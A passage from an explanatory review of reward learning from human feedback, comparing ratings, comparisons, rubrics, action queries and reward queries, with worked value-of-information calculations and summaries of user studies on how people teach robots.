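Comparisons became the usual way to train language models on human judgments. Here the prompt is the state, and the model's whole response is the action. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train the model on written demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. Raters then compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score responses consistently with the raters' choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score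 well.

Early projects often collected more than comparisons. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) mentions one in which raters scored six or more responses from 1 to 5 and then ranked them all. But developers often reduced such data to pairs of a chosen and a rejected response because pairs were easier to train on. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the common practice is still to train on rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary data. Some developers turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one, which discards the information about how much better the chosen response was.

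*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for preferring pairwise comparisons to ratings: they are simple, and they fit choice models like Bradley–Terry. A large project also employs many raters, and one rater's 3 may be another's 4. This difference cancels out if the same rater sees both responses. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) adds that ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale. A developer whose model is already good needs to know which response is best, but cannot tell from the ratings if five excellent responses all get the highest score. Most of the studies the paper cites favour comparisons, though it points out that ratings are quick to give and remain the default in most other applications. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites survey research from 2000 in which people who had to rank items gave more differentiated answers,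 with fewer extreme scores, than people who rated them.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could compare outcomes consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. They also tested perfect scores, supplied by a program. Comparisons still worked much better for the simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that scores were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the learning program used little more than the sign of each reward, neither was consistently better. So part of the advantage would remain even if people could score perfectly, because it comes from how the learning program works.

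Ratings have since returned as *rubrics*, lists of criteria with points for each. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, describe rubrics and comparisons as the two main sources of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that developers use rubrics directly as rewards and also to produce other types of feedback, by building pairs of better and worse responses and selecting good examples for the model to imitate. Some reward models now write a critique of a response before scoring it, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes.

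An expert can write a rubric that states in advance what makes a good answer, and a program can then score answers against it. A program may also be able to write the rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small language model on 1,204 health questions using automatically generated rubrics and graded it on 500 others using rubrics written by experts. Throughout training, this model scored higher than one trained with another generator's rubrics. Since the experiment used rubrics for both training and grading, it does not show that rubrics are better than comparisons.

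Yang and colleagues made that comparison with practising lawyers, who judged AI-written legal work at three levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons put the levels in nearly the order the researchers intended, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect), while their rubric scores reached only 0.15. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring with rubrics. The researchers had set the intended order by prompting a model to write better and worse versions, so a rubric that rewarded other qualities would have correlated poorly with it, but the gap is still very large. For training, though, Yang and colleagues cite work in which models that learned from rubrics followed instructions better than models that learned from comparisons. Practitioners have not settled on one type of feedback, and Fageot and colleagues argue for collecting both ratings and comparisons.

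### The reply from supporters of action queries

Supporters of action queries can point out that operators find it hard to give consistent ratings, and can cite the history of language-model training as support. A rating is direct evidence only if it is reliable, and an operator might rate the same outcome 3 today and 5 tomorrow. Comparisons reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* questions the usual assumption that a rater has a fixed probability of preferring one response to another, and suggests that the rater's state may affect the answer.

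They can also reply that people do not judge an act by its momentary reward. TAMER's trainers apparently took the future into account, and so did some of the people who compared clips. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to pass other cars. The raters tended to favour any progress towards passing one, which helped the agent do better than one that learned from the game's own score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* says that people sometimes shape the reward better than whoever wrote the original. But an agent that learns to value getting close to other cars for its own sake has learned the wrong thing for any road where overtaking is impossible.

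A person can choose between two attempts at a backflip without knowing how to do one. That counts against crediting the success of comparisons to action queries, though supporters of action queries could argue that picking one of two responses to the same prompt is close to answering one.

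## The case for choosing the kind of question each time

An agent only has to decide what to ask next, so it need not settle the debate over whether action queries or reward queries are better in general. A rating of mud could be valuable at the fork but is worthless on a motorway with no mud for miles. The rule that Cohn and colleagues proposed in 2010 allows either kind of question. The agent asks the one with the largest expected improvement after subtracting the cost of asking, or asks nothing if it expects no net gain from any question.

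The agent measures the improvement from every question in the same units as its reward, so it can compare a question about mud with one about steering or the state of a bridge. For each question, it has to predict how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its beliefs. The expected improvement, before subtracting the penalty for asking, is usually called the *expected value of information*. Cohn and colleagues call their way of calculating it Expected Myopic Gain.

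### Putting a value on an answer

Suppose the agent at the fork is 90 percent sure that mud is harmless. The short road is worth 8 if mud is harmless and 2 if it is harmful, so it averages 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2, or 7.4. The dry road is worth 6, so the agent plans to drive through the mud. It asks whether mud is harmful, and the operator, who always answers this question correctly, says yes. The agent switches to the dry road and now expects 6.

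It expected 7.4 before asking and 6 afterwards, so the answer seems to have cost it 1.4. But the 7.4 was too optimistic. The short road was only ever going to be worth 2 to this operator, and the agent has avoided it. The sensible comparison is between the new plan and the old plan, with both judged by what the agent now believes, which gives 6 − 2 = 4. Cohn and colleagues therefore define the gain from asking question q and hearing answer o as

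gain(q, o) = V(new policy, new beliefs) − V(old policy, new beliefs)

where V is the total future reward the agent expects from its current state. This gain can never be negative, because the new policy is the best one under the new beliefs. If the answer does not change the agent's plan, the gain is zero.

The agent has to choose its question before it hears the answer, so it averages the gain over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability:

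expected gain(q) = Σ P(o | q) × gain(q, o)

In the example, the answer "harmful" has probability 0.1 and yields a gain of 4, while "harmless" leaves the plan unchanged and so yields no gain. The expected gain from asking is 0.4, and the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is less than that.

The wrong definition gives the same average. The answer "harmless" would raise the agent's expectations from 7.4 to 8, and 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1.4 is also 0.4. Cohn explains in the 2016 thesis that the agent's current estimate of its old plan already averages over every answer it might hear, so on average an answer cannot change that estimate. The better definition helps interpret a single answer, but it does not change which question the agent asks.

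### An action query against a question about mud

With the odds at the fork back at one half and the noise parameter α back at 0.5, the agent can ask which road the operator would take. The answer will be "muddy road" with probability 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.12, or about 0.425. Only that answer changes the agent's plan. It raises the muddy road's average to about 7.16, which is 1.16 more than the dry road's 6, so the action query is worth 0.425 × 1.16, or about 0.49.

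The agent can instead ask whether mud is harmful. If the operator always answers correctly, the agent gains 2 in the half of cases where mud is harmless, so the question is worth 1.0, the most any question at this fork could be worth.

Suppose instead that the answer is right with probability p. When mud is harmless and the operator says so, the agent gains 2 by switching roads. When mud is harmful and the operator wrongly calls it harmless, the agent loses 4. The question is worth

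0.5 × p × 2 − 0.5 × (1 − p) × 4 = 3p − 2

as long as p is at least two thirds. Just below two thirds, the answer is too unreliable to act on and the question is worth nothing. To beat the action query's 0.49, p has to be above about 0.83.

The break-even point depends on how reliably the operator picks roads:

| α | Value of the action query | The question about mud is worth more if p is above |
|---|---|---|
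| 0.1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

So even at a single fork, the better kind of question depends on the operator. One who is very bad at choosing roads but knows that mud ruins the upholstery should get the reward query about mud, while a good driver who has never thought about mud in the abstract should get the action query.

The action query also has a small advantage over a question about mud that is answered equally accurately. At α = 0.5, the operator names the better road about 81 percent of the time, averaged over the two possibilities, and the action query is worth 0.49. A question about mud that the operator answers correctly 81 percent of the time is worth only 0.42. The action query is worth more because the response model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes do more harm, and the more harmful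 mistake here is driving through harmful mud. Whether real operators err in this way is an empirical question.

The break-even point also depends on the penalty for each query. If the penalty is 0.1 for the action query and 0.3 for the question about mud, perhaps because the operator has to stop and think, p has to be above about 0.90. If both penalties are greater than 1, the agent should take the dry road without asking.

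The agent has to know p and α, which is the obvious weakness of this approach. Suppose it believes that p is 0.95, and so values the question about mud at 0.85. If p is really 0.75, the question is worth 0.25 and the agent should have asked about the road. If p is really 0.6, an agent that trusts the answer does 0.2 worse on average than if it had never asked. The guarantee that gains are never negative holds only under the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about the operator.

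### When the rule picks the best question

Cohn and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal when the agent can ask exactly one question, in its current state, and commits to a fixed policy after hearing the answer. The proof is only a few lines long because the agent learns nothing more after that, so it only has to consider the improvement it expects from the answer.

The rule is "myopic" because the agent ignores everything it might learn later, even though it looks far ahead when it plans its driving. A planner that took future learning into account would in principle do better, but the calculation is intractable in all but the simplest cases.

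Ignoring later questions can be a serious mistake when the agent is unsure about more than one thing. Suppose there is also a one in five chance that the short road is blocked, which would make it worth 0 to any operator. The agent can ask a reward query about the mud or a transition query about whether the road is blocked. It will get correct answers to both, and asking either one subtracts 0.3 from the agent's return.

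The short road now averages 4. Learning that it is open would raise the average only to 5, still below 6, so the transition query on its own is worth nothing. Learning that mud is harmless would raise the average to 6.4, which is 0.4 above 6, and this happens half the time, so the reward query is worth 0.2. Neither value exceeds the penalty for asking, so the agent asks nothing.

But an agent that knew both answers would take the short road whenever it was open and the mud was harmless. That happens 40 percent of the time and gains 2, so the two answers together are worth 0.8. The best plan is to ask about the mud first, and about the blockage only if the mud is harmless. Asking reduces the gain by 0.45 on average, which leaves the agent 0.35 better off. Krueger and colleagues found the same fault with repeated ratings of a single option. With different kinds of question, the fault can make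 the agent dismiss a whole kind as useless.

### The 2010 experiments

Cohn and colleagues tested the rule in two tiny simulated worlds. In the "tree", the agent chose between two actions twice, ending in one of four states. In the "grid", the nine squares mentioned earlier, it had to get from a starting square to a goal, and an action could move it the wrong way. For each test, they drew 10,000 versions of the world at random from the agent's starting beliefs. In each version, the agent asked one question, got a perfect answer, and revised its policy. The score was how much better the new policy did than the old one in that version. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

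The experiment compared the rule with a random question and with two standards no real agent could meet. The "best fixed" question is the single question with the highest average score over all 10,000 versions, chosen in hindsight. The omniscient standard uses the best question for each version.

| Kind of question and world | Expected Myopic Gain | Random | Best fixed | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
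| Transition, tree | 0.0202 | 0.0137 | 0.0203 | 0.0473 |
| Transition, grid | 0.715 | 0.382 | 0.740 | 3.12 |
| Reward, tree | 0.0576 | 0.0530 | 0.0586 | 0.127 |
| Reward, grid | 1.23 | 0.851 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

The rule achieved at least 91 percent of the best fixed question's score in every row. Much of the shortfall comes from ties. In the grid, for instance, four transition queries about the same square looked equally good in advance, and the best fixed question, chosen in hindsight, is whichever of them happened to do best in that sample.

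The advantage over random questions varied a lot more. It was 87 percent for transition queries in the grid but only 9 percent for reward queries in the tree, where an agent might reasonably skip the calculation and ask a random question. For reward queries in the grid, the best squares to ask about were two near the start, because the agent had to pass through at least one of them and could use the answer to choose which.

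The experiments also tested cases where the conditions of the proof didn't hold. In one test, the agent unexpectedly received the answers to one or two random questions after asking its own. It still chose a good question but overestimated the question's value. For transition queries in the tree, it predicted a gain of 0.0212, but the question added only 0.0164 when one extra answer arrived and 0.0121 when two did, so the agent would have been too willing to ask it. When the agent could ask two questions, applying the rule twice beat the best fixed pair in two of the four cases, because the agent could pick its second question after hearing the first answer.

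The table doesn't show whether an agent should ask about rewards or transitions. In the reward tests the agent already knew every transition probability, and in the transition tests it already knew every reward, so it never had to choose between the two kinds of question. Cohn keeps the two settings apart in the thesis as well, and the version of the calculation for action queries considers only action queries. These experiments are good evidence that the calculation picks well among questions of the same kind. The case for using it to choose between kinds rests on argument rather than on these experiments, which also avoided the main difficulty, knowing how reliable the operator is, by using perfect answers.

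### The best question with a given number of answers

Someone also has to write the list of questions the rule chooses from. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, asked which questions should be on it. The burden of a question depends partly on how many possible answers it has, so they fixed that number, k, and allowed any question with k answers. They proved that there is always a best question that offers the user k ways for the agent to behave and asks which is best.

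The proof in Cohn's thesis starts with any question that has three possible answers. The agent would adopt some plan after each answer, so the question is an indirect way of choosing among at most three plans. The agent could instead ask directly, "Which of these three plans is best?" Whatever the user really wants, the answer gives the agent the best of the three, while the original question may lead it to one of the others. The direct question therefore does at least as well in every case, and so at least as well on average.

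The result holds for any beliefs the agent might have and any finite set of plans. It requires that the agent ask only one question and that the user pick the best plan without error. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out how hard the question is to answer.

The theorem weakens one argument for reward queries, that the agent should ask about rewards because it doesn't know the reward function. To act, the agent needs to know only which plan to adopt. At the fork, "Which road is better for you?" is worth 1.0 if the operator never errs, the same as a perfect answer about mud. The gap between 0.49 and 1.0 in the earlier calculation came entirely from assuming that operators make mistakes about roads but not about mud.

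They still have two good replies. First, people may make fewer mistakes about mud. Second, the theorem compares questions with the same number of answers. A rating from 1 to 10 has ten answers, so the theorem compares it with a choice among ten complete plans, which hardly anyone would want to make. A choice between two plans can easily be worth less than the rating.

The theorem favours comparison queries, not action queries, provided that people can compare the options. Those options are whole policies, whereas an action query asks about one step in one state. At the fork this makes no difference, because choosing a road settles the rest of the journey. On a longer trip, an agent might need several action queries to learn what it could learn from one choice between two routes.

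The result also fails to hold when the agent can ask more than one question. Suppose a user might rank four plans, A to D, in any order, and the agent can ask two questions with two answers each. If it asks "A or B?" and hears "A", then A, C and D could all still be the best, and one more comparison cannot identify the best one. But if the agent first asks whether the best plan is in the group A and B or the group C and D, its second question can compare the two plans that remain. Cohn and colleagues prove that questions about groups are always enough when the agent asks a series of questions. They add that people would find such questions hard to answer unless the groups are familiar categories. A user could probably answer "Motorway or back roads?" but would struggle to choose between two arbitrary lists of routes.

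Finding the best set of plans to offer is hard when there are many plans, but a method by Viappiani and Boutilier gives a good approximation. It builds the set one plan at a time, adding the plan that helps most at each step. The resulting question has at least 75 percent of the best possible value when the set has two plans, and at least 63 percent however large the set is.

Often the agent cannot ask the ideal question. Cohn gives the example of an estate agent who has two promising neighbourhoods in mind and time to show only one. The client cannot compare dozens of houses they have never seen, so the estate agent asks whether they have children, because one neighbourhood might have better schools. Cohn turned this into a method for machines. The agent works out which choice it would ideally offer the person, then picks, from the questions it is allowed to ask, the one whose answer would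 best predict the person's choice. When none of the allowed questions is close to the ideal one, the method can pick a poor substitute and miss a better question on another subject. But it does allow for a possibility that the two camps leave out of their argument, that a question about neither actions nor rewards may be the best way to find out which plan someone wants.

### Systems that combine several kinds of feedback

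Robotics researchers have often combined kinds of feedback in an order fixed in advance. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) have the robot start with demonstrations and then ask comparison queries about whatever is still unclear. They argue that this order gives the robot at least as much information as the reverse. The robot doesn't choose what the person demonstrates, so a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives. But the robot does design the comparison queries, and it can design better ones after it has seen the demonstrations.

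The argument is convincing for one comparison. For a series, it assumes that picking the most informative question each time does at least as well as any other series, but the paper notes elsewhere that choosing step by step doesn't guarantee this. In simulations, starting with demonstrations did consistently better, but only slightly.

Whether the robot got a demonstration mattered much more than when it got one. One demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 30 comparisons alone in a simulated driving task, and as much as 20 alone in a task with a simulated robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, probably because they were poor and made the robot confident about the wrong rewards.

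Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Each person tried training it with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better after the mixed training and said they would rather use that system again. They did not find the mixed training easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. Some of the robots that learned only from demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that they never reached for the goal.

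These robots did not choose between kinds of question as they went along. Bıyık and colleagues say that once a robot can actively request several kinds of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative and how burdensome each kind is. Cohn and colleagues took a similar view in 2010.

They also score a question by *information gain*, which measures how much the answer is likely to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward function. This differs from the value of the answer. Cohn's housing assistant might be very uncertain about how a user feels about high altitudes, but no home in Boston is at a high altitude, so asking could greatly reduce that uncertainty and still have no value.

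Information gain does allow a simpler rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop exactly when no single question would give enough information to justify the operator's time. The proof works because a series of answers never carries more information than the sum of what each would carry alone. The value of a series can exceed that sum, as in the example of the blocked road, where the two answers were worth 0.2 and 0 separately and 0.8 together. To use the simpler rule, however, somebody has to decide how much information would justify a minute of the operator's time.

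Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, returned to the expected value of information and used it while the robot was acting. Their robot asks people to compare two single actions, which combines features of an action query and a comparison query. It first learns action values for a range of possible tasks, each with its own reward function. Then, at every step, it estimates the value of asking about various pairs of actions, and asks about the best pair if its value is above a set threshold. In one example, a car is stuck behind a slower one and cannot move left. The car asks whether the person prefers to overtake on the right, as an impatient driver would, or slow down, as a cautious one would.

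The paper's formula seems to contain a mistake. It takes the value of the best action under each candidate reward function and then averages those values. At the fork, this gives (8 + 6) ÷ 2, or 7, before any question and still 7 on average after it, so every question would be worth zero. The agent does not know which candidate is true, so it has to average first and then pick an action, which gives 6. The paper describes the calculation correctly in words.

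Twenty-two people tried the system in a driving simulation, along with a version that asked at random and one that asked whenever it was most uncertain. All three asked between 8 and 10 questions on average. With the value-based version, the car's average speed was about 8 percent away from what the person wanted, compared with 11 percent for the random version and 15 percent for the uncertainty-based version. The uncertainty-based version also asked the same question on consecutive steps more than eight times on average, which the value-based version never did. People rated the value-based version highest on all five survey statements, though its lead over the uncertainty-based version was statistically significant on only one, about whether the questions came at important moments. The study is decent evidence that expected value is a good guide to when to ask and which options to offer.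 It doesn't show which kind of question is best, because every version asked the same kind. Myers and colleagues also assume that people answer at once, which they admit is a problem in city traffic.

Another solution is to let the operator choose which kind of feedback to give. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes someone teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The person might guide the arm through the whole job, then push it to correct the angle of the leg, and later rank several of its attempts. The robot learns one reward model from all of this. To learn from a demonstration, it generates slightly altered copies of the person's motion and trains the model to score the original higher. Unlike the robot in the study by Bıyık and colleagues, this one does not need anyone to specify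 beforehand which features of the task might matter.

Mehta and Losey agree that the right kind of feedback depends on the task, the person and what the robot has learned so far. If the person chooses the kind of feedback, the robot does not first have to estimate how reliable they are at each kind of answer. A person who has just watched the leg go on crooked also knows what needs correcting. But they cannot see where the robot's estimates are uncertain, and may spend ten minutes demonstrating something it has already learned. The robot can partly make up for this by asking for rankings on those uncertain points.

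## Which questions people answer easily and correctly

Operators who choose how to teach can avoid whatever they find hard, but an agent that chooses the questions has to know in advance which ones people can answer. The Michigan group guessed that people find action queries natural to answer, but did not test this. Other researchers have timed people's answers, asked them how hard the work felt and, less often, checked whether the answers were right.

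### Naming an action or judging one

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest test. Twenty people with no knowledge of machine learning each helped an agent learn a task in simulation. Ten told the agent which action to take next, and the other ten judged the action it had just taken. Those who named actions gave more accurate advice, gave more of it per attempt, and were willing to keep helping for longer. They also thought the agent followed their advice better.

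This is a little surprising, because Bignold and colleagues describe judging an action as easier than naming one, since a judge does not need to know the right action beforehand. They add that naming an action takes more time and effort as the number of possible actions grows.

The result supports the Michigan group, but the study was small, and each person gave only one kind of advice, so one group may have contained better teachers. The researchers could measure accuracy only because the task had right answers, which a question about someone's preferences does not. More importantly, the second group judged actions ("Was it right to turn left?"), whereas a reward query asks about a state ("How good is it to be driving through mud?"). Naming an action may well be easier than judging one but still harder than rating a state.

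### Time, effort and confidence

Cakmak and Thomaz had 18 people teach the robot Simon three kitchen skills and answer two questions about each skill. They timed both the questions and the answers, and at the end asked people which kind of question had been easiest and which hardest.

| Kind of question | Time to ask (seconds) | Time to answer (seconds) | Ranked easiest | Ranked hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
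| Was that right? | 14.1 | 3.3 | 10 people | 4 people |
| Does this feature matter? | 9.6 | 7.2 | 5 people | 7 people |
| Can you show me? | 7.4 | 24.1 | 3 people | 7 people |

The answer times differ a great deal, but the ease rankings do not differ significantly (p = 0.21). If people found all three kinds of query equally easy, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five. The quick answers to "Was that right?" also came after a long wait, because Simon had to perform the whole motion before asking. Counting Simon's time as well as the person's, that question and the one about features each took about 17 seconds, and a demonstration took about 31.

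Questions about features took longer to answer partly because some people did not understand them and needed to hear them again. Without these people, the average answer took 4.1 seconds, nearly as fast as answers to "Was that right?" Each kind of question was asked about only one skill (pouring cereal, pouring soda or adding salt), so differences between questions could partly be due to differences between skills.

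A fast answer can also leave out something important. Nearly everyone answered the questions about motions with a plain yes or no, although they were free to say anything. One person wrote afterwards that their "yes" held only for a full box of cereal. Another said it "depended" whether Simon could pour soda from different heights. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to understand answers like "sometimes".

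None of these three is an action query. A demonstration took 24 seconds because the person had to guide Simon's arm through an entire motion, but an operator at the fork can say "the dry road" in about a second. So the slow demonstrations are poor evidence against asking for single actions.

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) is a much larger study, with 144 people recruited online. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags, and half on captioning photographs. Everyone gave four kinds of help, five times each. They showed what to do by flying the craft with four keyboard controls or typing a one-word caption. They gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to a finished flight or caption. They chose the better of two flights or captions. They also marked the best part of a flight, or the part of the photograph that best justified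 a caption.

| | Landing the spacecraft | Captioning photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Felt hardest | Marking the best part | Marking the best part |
| Took longest | Marking, then choosing between two | Marking the best part |
| Most confident | Showing and thumbs | Showing, then thumbs |
| Order of preference | Showing, choosing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, choosing, showing, marking |

The researchers also measured mental effort by reaction time. While they worked, people had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and a slow reaction suggested that the main task was taking up their attention. By this measure, flying the spacecraft was more demanding than giving a thumbs up or down, although people's own ratings did not differ significantly. With captions, people reacted fastest while marking the photograph, which they had rated the hardest job. Koppol and colleagues suggest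 that the marking took so long that people had more chances to watch the circle. It would be unwise to rely on either measure alone.

They had expected a kind of help to become harder as the number of possible responses grew. Showing has by far the most possible responses, since ten key presses with four controls allow more than a million different flights. It was still among the easiest, probably because a pilot never thinks about most of those flights. Cohn, Singh and Durfee compared questions with equal numbers of answers, using that number as a rough measure of the burden on the user. It seems to be a very rough measure. The number matters for an agent that has to prepare for every possible answer, but it may not matter for a person who already knows what they want.

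Flying a whole landing is a demonstration, so it tests the Michigan claim no better than Simon's salt question did. Typing a caption is closer to an action query, because the person gives one short response to one situation. People were more confident in the captions they typed than in any other kind of help they gave, but they liked typing less than choosing a caption or giving a thumbs up or down. The comparison is still loose, because the correct caption for a photograph of a library doesn't depend on what the viewer wants.

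Reward queries are not well represented either. Thumbs-up feedback has two values and covers the whole flight, while a reward is a number for one moment. Marking the best part of a flight requires people to tell good moments from bad ones, and they found it hard, slow and frustrating. This is a reason to doubt that people can easily supply rewards step by step. But a reward query specifies the state to rate, so an operator who rates mud does not have to search a journey for the moment that mattered.

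The controls also strongly affect how people feel about demonstrating. In Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, 33 people taught a robot arm to play minigolf. Everyone watched 40 pairs of strokes and marked the ones they liked. Eighteen of them could also use six other kinds of feedback, including demonstrating a stroke by moving the arm themselves. About a quarter of these 18 opened the demonstration screen, but only two completed a demonstration. The researchers suggest that moving the arm took too much effort, that the robot may have intimidated people, or that people did not see what a demonstration would add. In contrast, the people who flew the spacecraft used only a keyboard, and they preferred demonstrating to everything else.

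The minigolf study also gives a reason not to choose questions by popularity. People with the extra options were more satisfied, and their robots hit the hole a median of 26.5 times in 80 strokes, compared with 5 times for robots that learned from marked pairs alone. But the option people ranked highest, marking a stroke as a model for later ones, had no measurable relationship with success. The option they ranked lowest was a slider for how much the robot varied its strokes, and low variation was weakly correlated with more hits. The program reduced the variation over the session anyway, so the correlation may only reflect the robots' improvement with practice.

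### Ratings and comparisons

A rating is closer to a reward than a thumbs up is, and people do not seem to mind giving one. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated stretches of simulated behaviour and generally did not find it difficult, according to a standard workload questionnaire they filled in afterwards. Ratings could still be worse evidence than comparisons if people give them easily but inconsistently.

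*Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of feedback with 30 people and Pepper, a humanoid robot learning to swing a ball on a string into a cup. One group gave each attempt between one and five stars. The other watched two attempts and picked the better one. In questionnaires, the two groups reported similar effort and found the systems about equally usable, although Beierling and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people find comparing easier.

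The robots that learned from comparisons first got the ball into the cup after 19 attempts on average, compared with 36 for the robots that learned from stars. They succeeded in 30 percent of all attempts, compared with 18 percent.

Each kind of feedback needed its own learning program, so the comparison program might simply have been the better learner. To check, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with two cameras that measured how far the ball had passed from the cup, and ran each program 30 times. The rating program now had the higher success rate, 25 percent to 19 percent, and the difference in how soon the robots first succeeded was not significant. The researchers conclude that the earlier difference came from the people, who were much better at comparing than at rating.

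That conclusion seems broadly right, but the test was slightly uneven. The cameras gave the rating program an exact distance, while people could only rate on a five-star scale. If ten early attempts all miss badly and a person gives each one star, the program learns nothing from the batch, however consistent the person is. Some of the shortfall may come from the scale rather than the people using it.

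The interviews show that people's standards changed. Early on, many raters gave five stars when the ball touched the rim of the cup. After the first success, they reserved five stars for attempts that went in. At least six of the 15 raters changed their strategy in this or a similar way, and nobody in the comparison group did. Two raters also gave higher scores than they thought the robot deserved, to encourage it. The program used only the ratings from the current batch of ten attempts for each update, which should have limited the effect of these inconsistencies.

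Ten people in the group that compared movements thought they had made mistakes, about as many as in the group that rated them, and several said that the two movements had looked too similar. The comparison group also replayed movements more often. But they could judge each attempt against another in front of them, while raters had to remember what three stars had meant a few minutes earlier.

People who gave star ratings did not report more difficulty than people who made comparisons, but their robots learned more slowly. An operator's feeling that a question is easy is therefore weak evidence that the agent can rely on the answer. This also applies to action queries, even if people find it natural to say what they would do.

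### What people mean when they give a reward

A person can also answer a different question from the one the agent asked. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) gave 18 people a video game in which a simulated robot called Sophie had to learn to bake a cake. Players could not tell Sophie what to do and could only send a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They could attach the reward to a particular object, such as the bowl. The instructions clearly described these messages as feedback.

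Many players used object rewards to give directions instead of feedback. Feedback should concern the object Sophie has just used, but for eight players fewer than half of the object rewards did. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it was sitting empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it that could deserve praise, so the players must have meant something like "pick this up next".

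This is some of the best evidence for action queries, because people who had only a reward signal tried to use it to name actions. It does not show that they would have judged rewards badly if they had been able to do both. An impatient player with no other way to give instructions would naturally use the reward signal. Beierling and colleagues addressed this by giving their minigolf teachers a separate button for guidance, so that people would not have to distort their feedback to steer the robot.

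Players also preferred praise to criticism. Nearly 70 percent of all rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Several said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that players may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

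Generous rewards like these can mislead an agent that adds rewards up. Suppose a player gives 0.4 for every harmless step. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, so repeating a harmless routine forever would be worth 0.4 × (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + …), or 1.2. Finishing the cake on the next step for the maximum reward of 1 would be worth only 0.75, so the agent would earn more by continuing to fetch spoons. Real players would presumably lose patience and stop rewarding it, and all but one of the 18 did teach Sophie to bake. An action query avoids this problem because an answer such as "pick up the bowl" doesn't include a reward that could be too high.

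The players also changed their behaviour as they came to understand how Sophie learned. They gave more rewards per action as the session went on, once they saw that the rewards were having an effect, and many stopped attaching rewards to objects when they noticed that it made no difference. People also adjust when they teach in other ways. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports that people teach differently depending on whether the robot makes errors, both when they choose from fixed answers and when they can teach freely. So an operator might name a safer road for a vehicle that has just made a mistake than for one that has been driving well. The usual response model for action queries can't represent this difference, because in it the operator's choice depends only on the state and their own rewards.

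### What counts as a correct answer

Researchers can check whether a ball went into a cup, but they have no independent record of how much someone minds mud. One solution is to assign people a preference. *CRED* (2026) describes a study in which 25 people answered comparison queries for robots that moved objects on a table or navigated. The instructions defined the true reward function, so the researchers could measure how closely the learned one matched it. This tests whether people can apply a preference they are given, but reporting their own half-formed preference may be harder.

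The other way is to use the score built into a game or simulation, but people may have good reasons to disagree with it. In the study with eight raters, people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour with similar scores. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* treats this as a strength of human ratings, which can reflect preferences that the score leaves out. The differences could equally be due to inconsistent rating. Showing people the same clip twice, some time apart, would help distinguish the two explanations.

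*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a clearer case of disagreement. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's score shown above it to help with close decisions. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower score, because movements that score well can look clumsy or indirect to a person. These answers count as errors when judged by the score, but if the robot is supposed to move in a way that people like, they are correct and the score is inaccurate.

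Action queries have the same problem, and it is harder to handle there. When an operator names a road that the agent rates as worse, the agent cannot tell whether the operator slipped, misjudged the distance or cares about something missing from its candidate reward functions. A person who answers a reward query by saying that mud is bad may also be mistaken about their own feelings, but they do not have to plan a route to answer.

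### Showing people a situation that has not happened

Both kinds of query can concern an imaginary state, which the operator must picture accurately to answer well. Cohn and colleagues suggested showing the state in video clips or annotated pictures, and later studies often use recordings. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, showed participants videos recorded from above and from where the user would be. It cites research in which people gave similar opinions about a robot whether they watched a recording or met the robot in person, when the task was fairly simple.

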